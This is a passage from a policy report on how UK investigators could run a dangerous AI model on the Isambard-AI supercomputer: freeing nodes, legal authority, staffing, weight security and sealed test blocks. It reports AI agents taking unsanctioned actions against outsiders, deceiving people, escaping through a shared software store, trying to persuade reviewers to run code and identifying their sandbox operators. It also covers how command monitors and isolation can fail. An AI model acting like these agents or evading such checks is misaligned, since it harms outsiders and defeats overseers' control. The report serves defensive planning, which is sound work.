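Suppose that every node in the second phase is running a 24-hour job and that the jobs started at evenly spread times. Then 1,320 ÷ 24 = 55 nodes become free every hour. Freeing four nodes would take about four minutes, 42 nodes about 46 minutes, and all 1,320 a full day. Many jobs finish early, which would shorten the wait, but a few very large jobs could lengthen it. If three 440-node jobs had just started, even a four-node job might wait nearly a day.

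A Slurm reservation keeps certain nodes for certain users from a set time, according to the *Advanced Resource Reservation Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm. This gives investigators a guaranteed start, but Slurm has to assume that every running job will use all the time it requested. *Building an Infrastructure for Urgent Computing* points out that the guaranteed start is therefore often later than if the job had queued. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues planned to let Isambard-AI's users book time this way, but noted in 2024 that the system still needed automation.

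Engineers can also drain particular nodes by closing them to new jobs and waiting for the current ones to end. BriCS already does this for maintenance. BriCS's *Planned Maintenance* announced that on 26 November 2026 a reservation would drain about half of the second phase, some 660 nodes, for nine hours of cooling work, while the other half would keep running jobs. So BriCS has a routine for clearing far more nodes than most investigations would need, though it normally gives users notice.

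Draining disrupts users little if they have notice. *Scheduled Maintenance Windows*, a guide for users of another Slurm cluster, describes the usual sequence. Slurm holds back any job that could not finish before maintenance starts, then cancels any job still running when it does.

Draining could take most of a day longer if investigators want particular nodes, perhaps neighbouring ones that are easier to separate from the rest of the machine. If *n* chosen nodes are each running a different 24-hour job, the last node becomes free after 24 × *n*/(*n* + 1) hours on average, which is about 19 hours for four nodes and more than 23 hours for 42.

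### Stopping other people's jobs

Preemption is faster because it stops jobs that are already running. SchedMD's *Preemption* describes three main ways Slurm can do this: suspending a job, putting it back in the queue or cancelling it.

Suspending a job wouldn't work here, because a suspended job stays in the node's memory, which the incident model needs. A job that goes back in the queue can later resume from its last saved state, if its owner wrote it to do so. Cancelling a job can disrupt others. BriCS's *Slurm Job Management* shows users how to make each job in a chain start only if the one before it succeeded, so cancelling one can block all the later ones until the owner notices.

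Slurm can also warn a job before stopping it and allow it some time to save its work. If every job on the second phase saved everything in its GPUs' fast memory at once, that would be 1,320 × 384 GB, or about 507 TB. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues report that the main store can take in up to 1,980 GB a second, so saving it all would take just over four minutes at full speed. A 15-minute warning therefore looks generous, but it would help only users whose programs react to it, and many researchers simply save their work every hour or so.

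If administrators stop jobs without warning, the amount of work lost depends on which jobs they stop. On the same assumptions, the average job has been running for 12 hours. If nobody had saved anything, clearing 42 nodes at random would destroy 504 node-hours of work, or about 2,000 GPU hours. Clearing the whole second phase would destroy about 63,000 GPU hours. But administrators can set Slurm to stop the youngest jobs first. The 42 youngest would have run for only 23 minutes on average, so stopping them would destroy about 64 GPU hours of work.

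Preemption is off by default in Slurm, and turning it on requires a full restart of the scheduler, which engineers should not try for the first time during an emergency. BriCS's scheduling guidance doesn't mention preemption. BriCS's engineers could get the same result manually by reserving nodes for the investigators and cancelling the jobs on them. The investigators couldn't do this themselves, because only administrators can run most of the commands that change Slurm's settings, according to Ubuntu's *scontrol*.

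The table gives rough delays on a full machine, counted from the order to clear it. The first two rows follow from the 24-hour limit and the assumptions above. The last two are guesses that allow time for nodes to clean up after the old jobs.

| Method | 4 nodes | 42 nodes | 1,320 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the queue, any nodes | 4 minutes | 46 minutes | 24 hours |
| Draining chosen nodes | 19 hours | 23 hours | 24 hours |
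| Preemption with a 15-minute warning | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | up to 1 hour |
| Preemption without warning | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | up to 30 minutes |

The ordinary queue isn't in the table because its delay depends on who else is waiting. BriCS tells users to treat even Slurm's predicted start times as a rough hint.

The urgent job would also have to obey the 24-hour limit. BriCS agreed this limit with the bodies that allocate time, and refers requests for longer runs to them. Restarting a model once a day is a small nuisance when the job is reading logs, but it would be a bigger problem in a week-long rerun of an attack, where hundreds of agents would have to resume exactly where they had stopped.

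### Who can give the order

BriCS's engineers would enter the commands to clear capacity, but they would want someone else to take responsibility for the decision. Their own rules don't quite cover an emergency elsewhere. BriCS's *Resource Management Model* lets administrators suspend or cancel jobs to protect "the overall health of the service", but an attack on a hospital in Leeds, for example, wouldn't threaten the supercomputer in Bristol.

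The university has wider powers under its access terms. It may "make changes, disrupt or turn off the System", and it may withdraw features to comply with a government authority's requirements. It also accepts no liability for the machine being unavailable, so users who lost work could reasonably complain but would be unlikely to get compensation.

The published excerpt of UKRI's grant, in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, does not give the government priority in an emergency, although the grant's access principles would have been a natural place to do so. The excerpt names AISI's predecessor among the public bodies the machine should serve and lets either the university or the funder approve users, but it gives AISI no right to remove other users. The full grant might contain further terms.

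The clearest authority is the right of UKRI and BIST to pause the projects that won the AI Open Access call if there are "urgent national requirements". How a pause would work in practice is uncertain. When a project runs out of hours, Slurm starts no more of its jobs but never kills those already running, according to BriCS's *How Isambard works*. If a pause works the same way, nobody would lose work and the nodes would be free within a day. To free the nodes sooner, UKRI would have to ask BriCS to cancel running jobs.

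The order to clear capacity should probably come from UKRI or BIST, with BriCS carrying it out under the university's terms. AISI and the Cabinet Office could only request it, except on AISI's own share. The university could also volunteer some of its own time. It had 5% of Isambard-AI in June 2025 (Williams, 2025, *The Isambards*), or about 68 nodes on average. That is enough for a 42-node job and would inconvenience only the university's own staff.

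The government's last resort is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to the country's security. The government can use these regulations to requisition property, with or without compensation. An AI attack that shut hospitals or cut off water would probably qualify. But ministers must also be satisfied that existing powers would be too slow or too weak, which would be hard to argue while UKRI and the university could clear the nodes themselves. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within a week. The government did not use these powers even for COVID-19. They would matter mainly if the university refused to help, which is hard to imagine.

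### Earlier emergencies

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best-known case of research supercomputers being switched to urgent work in a crisis. In March 2020 the American government, technology companies and universities formed the COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium, which gave researchers free computing time on its members' machines. It started with about 330 petaflops and grew to 43 members with about 600 petaflops. Its projects included studies of possible drugs, airflow and demand for hospital beds (Cohen and Patel, 2024, *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*).

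UKRI joined in May 2020 with more than 20 petaflops. Its contribution included ARCHER, then the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, and DiRAC, a group of machines that normally serves astronomers and particle physicists. Some of those physicists turned to epidemiology and ran a model of the epidemic in England on DiRAC's machine in Durham.

The consortium reviewed proposals as they arrived and generally answered within days, which was very quick for supercomputing but would be slow in a cyberattack. Members also volunteered their computing time. The pandemic is therefore better evidence of how fast scientists can approve each other's projects than of whether a government can take a machine from people who are using it.

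A closer precedent is SPRUCE, an American system for urgent computing from the 2000s. It gave emergency teams electronic "right-of-way tokens", which they could pass on to a colleague and activate through a website. Each computing centre decided in advance how to respond. On some machines, the urgent job ran next. In 2006, two centres promised to kill running jobs to make room, with turnarounds of 10 and 15 minutes. Centres gave their approval when they issued the tokens, so teams didn't have to seek it during an emergency.

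SPRUCE ran at five sites on TeraGrid, a network of research supercomputers, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *New computer software enables rapid response to time-critical emergencies*. Its developers had flash floods and wildfires in mind and hoped that all the largest American supercomputers would offer such a service. That didn't happen, but individual centres continued the work. *Implementations of Urgent Computing on Production HPC Systems* (Choi, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2012) describes on-demand reservations on a machine at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which had already processed data after real disasters.

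The American government has since tried to make the pandemic arrangement permanent. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed a standing reserve of computers and experts. Under the proposal, agencies would also agree procedures beforehand so that the next mobilisation would delay existing work less, according to a passage quoted in OODA Loop's *Inspired by COVID-19 HPC Consortium, Cabinet-Level National Science and Technology Council's Blueprint*. Almost three years later, the reserve had a pilot office but was not yet operating.

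On 21 August 2024, 20 experts, mostly from government agencies, met in Washington to discuss how the reserve would handle a huge gas leak and a volcanic eruption. Cohen and Patel, who ran the exercise, report that agencies could solve technical problems fairly quickly, but that getting the authority to share resources could take months, even in a crisis. The participants were invited insiders, and they didn't move any jobs on a real computer. Britain's problem is also simpler, because one funder and one university control Isambard-AI. Still, the finding fits Britain, where clearing 42 nodes takes less than an hour but the rules on who may order it are scattered across several documents.

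None of these emergencies involved a program that might attack the computer it was running on. A storm forecast can safely share a machine with other people's work, and its developers have usually tested it for years. An incident model may be unfamiliar, and investigators may have to isolate its nodes before running it. They might also need to keep their results secret for weeks, whereas scientists wanted to make their COVID-19 results public. The precedents help in estimating how fast a centre can free nodes, but they are a poor guide to how soon it could safely run a dangerous model on them.

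### The people

A rough estimate from its budget is that BriCS's team has at most a hundred people, and probably far fewer. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the hardware at over £200 million and the whole service at over £300 million across five or six years. Most of the running cost is electricity and the support team comes second, which leaves less than about £9 million a year for staff.

Keeping one engineer at a desk day and night takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and each person covers little more than 30 of them after holidays and sickness. An on-call rota would be cheaper. BriCS accepts helpdesk requests only from members of an active project, and its guidance doesn't mention nights or weekends. An emergency agreement would need to include a telephone number that someone answers at any hour.

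BriCS also won't install users' software or help them run it, so the investigators would have to bring at least two engineers, one who has run large models across several nodes and one who knows Isambard-AI. Some faults are easy to miss without experience of the machine. For example, if the library that passes data between GPUs doesn't match the other software, it can silently fall back to a much slower connection than Slingshot. The model still runs, but very slowly, and an engineer new to Isambard-AI could spend an afternoon finding the cause.

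An emergency program can also stop working when the machine's other software changes. To catch this, SPRUCE's developers regularly tested each emergency program on each machine, a practice they called warm standby. An early listing gave reliability ratings from 59% to 98% for programs last tested between 8 and 45 days before. Isambard-AI's designers also meant its software to change often, so a model that ran in June may fail in December. A monthly one-hour test of a trillion-weight model on four nodes would use only 16 GPU hours.

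There is no public sign that anyone in Britain has rehearsed this, either in a discussion like the one in Washington or on the machine itself.

### From the first call to the first result

Suppose a water company calls AISI after an attack and sends its logs. AISI wants to run a trillion-parameter open-weight model on four nodes to analyse them, and the first useful result is an account of what the attacker did. The table compares a team that has prepared with one whose only preparation is an AISI project on Isambard-AI.

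| Step | Prepared | Unprepared | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody approves the work | 1 hour | 1 to 3 days | estimated |
| Investigators get accounts | done | a few hours | invitation system documented, time estimated |
| Four nodes become free | 5 to 30 minutes | up to 24 hours | 24-hour limit documented, wait estimated |
| The weights arrive | done | 15 minutes to 2 hours or more | calculated from network speeds |
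| The software works on all four nodes | done | 1 to 2 days | estimated |
| The model loads and passes basic checks | 1 hour | 2 to 4 hours | estimated |
| The model reads the logs | 3 to 8 hours | 3 to 8 hours | Hugging Face documented "hours", range estimated |

The prepared team would have its result in roughly 5 to 11 hours. The unprepared team would need about two to six days, even if it waited for nodes and downloaded the model while its engineers worked on the software. A team with no project would first spend about a month on the Gateway route. These totals exclude the time needed to isolate the nodes, which is short for reading logs but much longer for running a hostile agent.

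The two phases of Isambard-AI have separate storage, so a model saved on one can't be accessed from the other, and the university doesn't back up users' files. The prepared team could solve both problems by keeping a copy of its model on each phase, which would also let it run the model on the first phase if the second were down. Cambridge, the other AIRR site, is a less certain fallback for now. It has been upgrading its data centre since June 2025, with work due to continue until December 2026, and the University of Cambridge's *West Cambridge Data Centre Upgrade and Planned Disruption* reports some unexpected interruptions.

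Approval and software account for nearly all of the difference between the two teams, and stopping other users' jobs would speed up neither. Even a rerun of the Hugging Face attack with 1,200 agents, on about 68 nodes, would typically wait only an hour and a quarter at the front of the queue.

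## Securing the model on a shared university machine

BriCS, which runs Isambard-AI in Bristol, could free enough nodes for most investigations within a day. Before investigators start a dangerous model on those nodes, they have to guard against outsiders stealing its weights and against the model attacking systems outside the investigation, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A defence against one risk is often useless against the other. For example, strong login checks keep thieves out but don't stop an agent that the investigators have started themselves.

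The weights of a closed frontier model may well be worth more than the supercomputer. Theft of an open-weight model matters much less, unless investigators have fine-tuned their copy to remove its safeguards, which makes it more dangerous than the public version. Whichever model investigators use, the victim's logs also need protection because they can contain passwords or medical records.

The risk of an outside attack depends on what the investigators let the model do. A model that only reads logs doesn't need tools or an internet connection. An attacker might have planted text in the logs to mislead it, but without tools the worst it can do is give a false account of the attack, which a person can check. An agent in a rerun of the attack has to run commands, so it could do harm whether its weights are open or closed.

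### How Isambard-AI keeps intruders out

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues, who designed Isambard-AI, wanted it to withstand "sponsored hackers and corporate espionage" because it is a prominent national facility.

Users log in through their own university or employer, usually with a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone app. Isambard's web portal then checks which projects they belong to and issues a short-lived certificate for remote login. According to Williams and Alam, users reach the machine through a gateway server that does very little else, so it offers attackers few ways in.

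Administrators connect separately, through an encrypted private network. BriCS manages their accounts in Amazon's cloud and gives each account only the permissions its owner needs. Every request to the management software must also include an encrypted token. The narrowest kind of token allows one type of request to one service, so someone who stole it might be able to check whether a node is working but not change its settings.

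The designers also assumed that somebody would get in eventually. The machine sends its logs to an off-site security centre, where an intruder can't easily erase them, and the university can cut the network connection. When Williams and Alam described this in April 2024, before the machine opened, the team was still working on test attacks, staff training and incident response procedures. It has presumably done much of that since.

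Users' accounts are probably the easiest way for an attacker to get in. Isambard-AI has thousands of users, and its login system relies on their home institutions to identify them. An emergency project would be safer with new accounts for a few named people, each with a physical security key.

### Separating one group from another

HPE's management software for Isambard-AI can divide the machine between groups of users, called tenants. Each tenant gets its own whole nodes, including one for logging in, and an administrator with no power over the rest of the machine. Tenants therefore don't share processors or GPUs.

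Tenants share the Slingshot network, but its hardware blocks traffic between their virtual networks. Every packet carries a label for its tenant's virtual network, and users can't see or change these labels. The file system is on dedicated servers that never run users' programs, so an attacker can't plant a program there by submitting a job.

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues nevertheless called this "soft" multi-tenancy in 2024, and reported that HPE planned to move towards "harder" multi-tenancy with stronger isolation. Cloud engineers usually call separation soft when tenants broadly trust each other, as teams in one company might, and hard when it is designed for tenants who may attack each other. Isambard-AI's tenants had their own nodes but shared the management software, network switches and main storage, and a flaw in any of these could let one tenant reach another.

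The main storage is a possible weak point because it uses Lustre, a file system common on supercomputers. By default, Lustre accepts a node's report of which user is requesting a file without verifying it. Someone who took full control of one node could therefore impersonate another user and request that user's files. A thief could use this to get the incident model, or an agent could use it to get other people's data. Administrators can restrict what each group of nodes can access, but they would have to do so before the investigation started.

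At the time of that description, engineers were still testing the first phase. The full machine now has thousands of users, so it is harder to assume that they are all trustworthy. The plans for the second phase also included a separate 3.6-petabyte store for tenants with sensitive data, such as medical records. BriCS would have to confirm how much stronger the separation between tenants has become, and outside testers should try to break it before anyone relies on it.

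### The attack on ARCHER

The best-known break-in at a British research supercomputer was at ARCHER in Edinburgh. Its operators closed it on 11 May 2020 after discovering intruders on its login nodes. Several centres in Germany and Switzerland shut down machines in the same week. At some of the European sites, the attackers had installed programs to mine cryptocurrency.

The attackers seem to have got in with stolen SSH keys, which are files used to log in remotely. A copied key works until somebody cancels it. Researchers often have accounts at several supercomputing centres and may use the same key for all of them, so one stolen key can give an attacker access to several machines.

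ARCHER stayed closed for about eleven days. The operators cancelled every existing password and key, and afterwards users needed both a new password and a new key protected by a passphrase.

Isambard-AI's expiring certificates protect well against this kind of theft, because a stolen certificate soon becomes useless. But they don't stop a thief who controls a researcher's laptop and waits for the researcher to log in.

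The length of the closure matters as much as its cause. UKRI committed ARCHER to COVID-19 research that same month, so Britain lost one of the machines assigned to its pandemic response. A similar closure of Isambard-AI would last longer than many cyberattacks. An attacker who knew that AISI planned to use the machine in a crisis would also have a reason to break into it first.

### How much protection a closed model needs

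RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a useful scale of five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level is defined by the kind of attacker its defences should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an amateur | one person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | a professional hacker looking for an easy target | one person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
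| 3 | a criminal gang or an insider | ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | a leading cyber power in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | a leading cyber power in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND thought that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5. In the nearer term, it advised them to keep few copies of the weights, limit the number of people who can access them, and prepare for dishonest staff.

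Isambard-AI's designers had level 4 attackers in mind, but that doesn't establish that the machine meets level 4. Letting thousands of outsiders run their own programs on a machine goes against most of RAND's advice. A reasonable guess is that the ordinary service is at level 2, with some features of level 3. That is plenty for an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model would probably want at least level 3, and would be reluctant to accept less protection in Bristol than on its own systems.

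The UK government's security classifications support the same conclusion, although nobody has published an official conversion between them and RAND's levels. Most government work is classified OFFICIAL. Departments protect it against ordinary criminals and activists but accept some risk from foreign intelligence services. SECRET systems are supposed to withstand highly capable attackers, including states. So OFFICIAL probably corresponds to level 2 or 3, and SECRET to about level 4.

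The University of Bristol's terms rule out SECRET work and leave users to apply their own controls for OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material. AISI would therefore have to write a security plan for the investigation and show that it worked, rather than just give a developer the university's existing plan.

A developer would probably ask about security certificates too. The national login federation that Isambard-AI relies on is covered by its operator's certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. That certificate doesn't cover the supercomputer, and in April 2024 Williams and Alam still listed compliance as a task for the near future. Developers would need to know which certificates BriCS and its counterpart at Cambridge have since obtained for their machines. Even a certificate for a whole site would show mainly that its managers identify risks and follow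 a plan to control them, not that the site could stop a foreign intelligence service.

There is also no agreed security standard for outside examiners of AI models. RUSI (2026) studied the risks of theft and tampering with support from Google, a developer with an interest in strict rules for outsiders. Its researchers found that these risks "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised", according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. They recommend agreeing on tiers of access and the controls for each. Until those are agreed, AISI would have to negotiate the requirements with each developer, and would lose time doing so in the first days of an emergency.

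### When AISI's own tests went wrong

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving one of its research systems, which led AISI to discover the supply-chain attack that Mythos 5 had attempted.

The data came from a hacking exercise that AISI had run 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Some involved deceiving people who were obstructing the agents. The most serious attempts failed, in one case because a human reviewer rejected an agent's code. AISI has found no real harm.

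Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and evidently misbehaved in nine of them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. These rates are a poor guide to other tests because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

None of the agents had broken out of its sandbox, the sealed environment that separated it from AISI's other systems. They could already reach the internet because AISI had deliberately given them access, to let them download tools and to see what a capable attacker could do. The developers' filters against hacking were also off. OpenAI, by contrast, had meant to keep its agents offline, but they got out through the software store that its systems shared. Investigators in Bristol would have to avoid both allowing too much access and overlooking a connection.

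AISI ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, so agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI had no system to watch the exercise as it ran, and the alert came from its general security monitoring. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said soon afterwards that detection after the fact "will not be enough" (UKTN (2026)).

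AISI also found that a mistake in some runs of the exercise led the agents to believe they couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that the agents had no explicit instructions about what they were not allowed to do online. But the mistake only partly explains the agents' behaviour, because agents in some other runs misbehaved even though they had all the information they needed to solve the task as intended.

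AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October it announced that it had tightened its control of internet access, introduced live monitoring, and changed how it designs the tests and their environments (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). The NCSC helped with the work, and AISI was able to resume most testing that week. The pause lasted about two months, which may help in estimating how long it would take to build a safe environment for agents from scratch.

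### Which changes would work in Bristol

Bristol could easily copy the controls on internet access and make them stricter. AISI sometimes wants its agents to have some internet access to measure what they could do with it, but an investigator studying why a model attacked a company can use a simulated internet. AISI has already built a simulated version of its own incident. The university's rule about approved locations for data wouldn't stop a hostile agent, so BriCS would need to block the internet connection.

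Live monitoring would take more work. Isambard-AI's off-site security centre watches for intruders, which is useful, but similar general monitoring missed AISI's agents for three days. Investigators would need a second model to examine each command before the agent can run it. They would have to run that model on Isambard-AI, because a commercial one would require an internet connection.

One copy of a trillion-weight model, running on four nodes, should be enough to monitor 560 agents. If each agent takes one action every 30 seconds, together they take about 19 actions a second. If the monitor reads 2,000 new tokens for each action, it has to read about 37,000 tokens a second, or about 2,300 for each of the 16 GPUs on the four nodes. With a model like Kimi K2.6, which uses 32 billion weights per token, each GPU could in theory read about 15,000 tokens a second, and a third of that speed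 should still be enough. If each check takes two seconds, the checks would add about 33 minutes to a 1,000-step run.

But the monitor can miss things. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. Monitors usually read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, and newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing it down. So a monitor is useful for stopping most bad actions early, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard between the agent and the internet.

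The redesigned tests need no special hardware, so AISI could bring them to Bristol. But an investigation may need the conditions that AISI now tries to avoid. OpenAI's impossible tasks provoked cheating that investigators might not see again if they made every task solvable or told the agents to leave outside systems alone. Investigators could compare runs with and without that instruction, but some runs would have to keep the original conditions. The environment therefore has to be safe even when the agents behave as badly as possible.

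The Australian government's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, takes the same approach. It warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends using passwords and keys that testers can quickly cancel, and practising an emergency shutdown. Bristol could do both within its existing systems. Isambard-AI already uses short-lived credentials, and BriCS could practise the shutdown during planned maintenance.

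### A sealed block of 42 nodes

For the most dangerous work, BriCS could seal off Isambard-AI's first phase, whose 42 nodes already have their own cabinet and about a petabyte of their own storage. The 38 nodes that BriCS offers for general work could hold nine copies of a trillion-weight model, with each copy spread over four nodes. With eight copies for the agents and one for the monitor, the system could run about 560 agents, compared with the roughly 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. That should be enough to study how agents cooperate, but not to reproduce the attack at full scale.

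Alternatively, BriCS could create a logical block, a separate tenant on the second phase with no outside connections. This would be quicker to set up, and the block could be much larger. However, the tenant would still share management software, switches and possibly storage with other users, so it suits an open-weight model better than a closed one.

Making a physical block would involve these steps.

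Other users should be moved off the machine. Clearing the nodes could take as little as 20 minutes if BriCS stops the jobs already running. Clearing the storage is harder, because it is probably full of other people's work and the university keeps no backups. Copying a full petabyte elsewhere would take 22 hours at 100 gigabits a second. Disconnecting that storage and bringing in a small server with a few flash drives would be faster, since the incident model takes up only a few terabytes, and would leave other users' files untouched.

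**Engineers would have to cut every connection**, internal ones as well as the internet. BriCS planned for the site's machines to share services such as the login portal, the firewall and usage records, and OpenAI's incident showed how a shared internal service can become a way out. The first phase also shares a prefabricated data centre with Isambard 3, so engineers would have to check the systems that control power and cooling.

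Cutting the connections would break some of Isambard-AI's defences. Users couldn't log in through their universities, administrators couldn't use their accounts in Amazon's cloud, and the off-site security centre would stop receiving logs. The block would need its own log server and local accounts, which the management software supports. BriCS would have to set up and test the accounts beforehand.

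An engineer can usually download a missing library in a minute. In a sealed block, somebody would have to fetch it outside, scan it and carry it in on a drive, which might take half an hour. A few dozen such trips could take up two working days, so a prepared team would keep a complete copy of the software in the block. For a hacking test, the block would also need some x86 servers as targets.

The agents may also work out where they are running. In an earlier experiment, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide whose platform it was. The agent still identified AISI and one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An incident model that learned it was under investigation might behave better than it had before, so investigators should start with freshly installed nodes and remove old logs, staff names and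 project titles.

The developer could encrypt the model's weights and send them to a server outside the block, where an investigator would copy them to a drive and carry the drive inside. Reading a terabyte from a drive at two gigabytes a second takes just over eight minutes. The developer could withhold the decryption key until its own engineer was in the room, so nobody could use a copy stolen on the way.

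Encryption doesn't protect the model while it runs, because the GPUs have to work on the decrypted weights. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs can hide their memory from the machine's administrators, but only if the CPU has a matching feature, and Isambard-AI's Grace CPUs appear to lack it. A dishonest administrator could therefore copy the weights while the model was running.

To guard against a dishonest administrator, the plan would limit access to perhaps a dozen named people from AISI, BriCS and the developer, and require two of them to be present whenever anyone touched the machine. British security clearance usually takes weeks, so the British staff would need it in advance. An engineer flying in from San Francisco would take most of a day to reach Bristol, so it makes sense to start loading an open-weight model in the meantime.

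**Investigators should take out only plain text, and somebody should read it before it leaves.** They need to take their findings away, but any drive they carry out could hold stolen weights or a program that an agent has written. AISI's agents had tried to persuade people to run their code, and in a sealed block the investigators are the only people an agent could try to persuade.

Some investigations might need a permanent link, for instance to let specialists in London question a closed model. BriCS could limit the link's speed to slow any theft of the model. At one megabit a second, the link could carry about 30,000 tokens of text a second, far more than anyone can read, but a thief would need 93 days to copy a one-terabyte model, or about 46 after compressing it to half the size. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had started to limit outgoing data around its own weights for the same reason,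 and Bristol's terms already let the university slow down a user's transfers. A slow link does little to stop an agent from attacking outsiders, because a harmful message can be very short, so investigators should use the link only for a model without tools.

The university's network kill switch wouldn't stop a program inside a block that already had no network, so staff would need a way to cut power to the cabinet without shutting down Isambard 3 next door. They should practise using it. A sudden loss of power might destroy unsaved records of what the agents had done, so the log server should have its own power supply.

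Afterwards, the investigators should erase the data they stored. Overwriting a full petabyte might take about three hours, if the first phase's drives can write as fast as those in the second. Overwriting isn't fully reliable on flash drives, though, because they keep spare areas that ordinary programs can't reach. If the investigators have encrypted everything on the drives, they can destroy the key instead, which takes seconds. They could also shred the small server's drives.

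An agent that had gained full control of a node might also have changed its firmware, the built-in software that starts before everything else. Engineers would have to reinstall the firmware before giving the nodes back to researchers.

The table sets out what the main measures achieve. The times are estimates for a team that has practised.

| Measure | Protects against | What it leaves open | Extra time |
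|---|---|---|---|
| No outside connections | both dangers | drives that people carry in and out | 1 to 2 hours, then slower work throughout |
| Separate encrypted storage | theft | weights in the GPUs' memory while the model runs | under 1 hour |
| Named staff in pairs | theft | two dishonest or deceived people | none, or up to a day if somebody has to fly in |
| A model that checks each command | outside attacks | agents that hide their intentions | about 2 seconds per action |
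| A practised power cut | outside attacks | harm done before anybody notices | none |
| Text-only results, read by a person | both dangers | secrets hidden in ordinary text | minutes per document |
| Wiped drives and new firmware | theft, and programs left behind | copies that somebody has already taken | up to a day, after the investigation |

### Choosing the right amount of security

A sealed block would be excessive for most work. If investigators are only using an open-weight model to read logs, they need a private project and a short list of users, and the model should have no tools. This setup might add an hour to the 5 to 11 hours a prepared team would need to produce its first results. If the logs contain medical records or passwords, the team should also encrypt the logs and delete them afterwards.

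An open-weight model that acts as an agent needs strong barriers against outside attacks but few against theft. A monitor, a practised shutdown procedure and a separate tenant with no outside connections would probably be enough, and a prepared team might have it running in a day. The investigators could let more people see the weights and would not need the flight from San Francisco. They would still need to protect any version they had made more dangerous.

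A closed model that only answers questions needs strong protection against theft but little against outside attacks. A closed model that acts as an agent needs everything in the table. Even with practice, preparing the block for either would probably take one to three days, depending on how quickly BriCS could clear the nodes and the developer's engineers could arrive. Without practice it would take weeks, because somebody would have to buy servers, get staff cleared and persuade the developer that the result was safe. By then the attack might be over, although the investigators could still learn how to prevent the next one.

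A sealed block might reach RAND's security level 3. Level 4 is doubtful in a prefabricated data centre in a university car park, where other people need access to the machine next door. If a foreign state badly wanted the weights, a developer would be right to hesitate to put them there.

AISI and BriCS could settle many of the technical uncertainties using only an open-weight model. They could seal off a few nodes during planned maintenance, load the model as if it were secret, and ask the NCSC to try to steal it. A second team could tell an agent to reach a harmless target outside those nodes and see whether it succeeded. AISI has already used AI models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes. The government has also found and fixed over 1,000 possible weaknesses in its systems in two pilots with AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences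 against growing AI risks* (2026). The same methods could find a forgotten connection in Bristol before a hostile agent did.

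## Other places to do the work, and the cost of a prepared reserve

Sealing off nodes in Bristol is worth practising only if Bristol is the right place for the work, and some jobs would be better done elsewhere. Investigators could use the developer's own computers, with government staff in the room, or rent servers from a cloud company. They could also stay on the platform AISI already runs, or ask a defence site or an ally for help.

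There seems to be no official comparison of these options, so most entries in the table are judgements based on public information. The speeds assume that somebody has already agreed the contracts and tested the software.

| Place | Speed | Size | Security | Independence from the developer | Cost to the government | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR | first results in 5 to 11 hours | 5,448 chips in Bristol, at least 576 in Cambridge | enough for open-weight models; closed ones need a sealed block | high | no fee, but delays research | (c), and large versions of (a) |
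| Developer's own computers | about a week to start, going by METR's visit | whatever the developer will lend | weights never leave | low | staff and travel | (b) |
| Commercial cloud | hours for a few servers, perhaps weeks for hundreds of chips | very large | good against outsiders, but the provider controls the hardware | medium | about $100 an hour for eight chips in 2024 | backup for (a) and (c) |
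| AISI's own platform | hours | unpublished | tightened in autumn 2026 | high | unpublished | small versions of (a) |
| Defence or intelligence site | unknown | unpublished | probably the highest | high | unknown | (b), if the developer won't host it but will release the weights |
| An ally's machines | days to weeks | up to nearly four times Isambard-AI | varies | high, but the ally has to agree | negotiable | overflow from (a) |

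### Where each job should go

The developer's own computers are usually the best choice for job (b), running a closed model. The weights don't have to be moved, the software already works, and the engineers who wrote it are on site. Investigators can also start fairly soon. METR's team arrived at OpenAI eight days after the company publicly disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

The drawback is that the developer decides what government staff can see. Staff could reduce the problem by asking on the first day for a digital fingerprint of every log file, a short number that changes if anybody edits the file later. But the fingerprints wouldn't reveal files that the developer had left out, and missing transcripts held METR up.

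If the government didn't trust the developer to host the inquiry, and could somehow get the weights, a defence site would probably protect them better than a university could. Little is public about the computers at such sites. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's 2025 map of public research computing includes only one, the Atomic Weapons Establishment at Aldermaston, and gives no details of its machines. Aldermaston also designs nuclear warheads, which makes it a questionable place to bring a program suspected of breaking into computers. The Ministry of Defence has a contract with Google for cloud computing that runs cut off from the internet. That might suit a closed model other than Gemini, for which Google would be supplying the computing for an inquiry into its own model.

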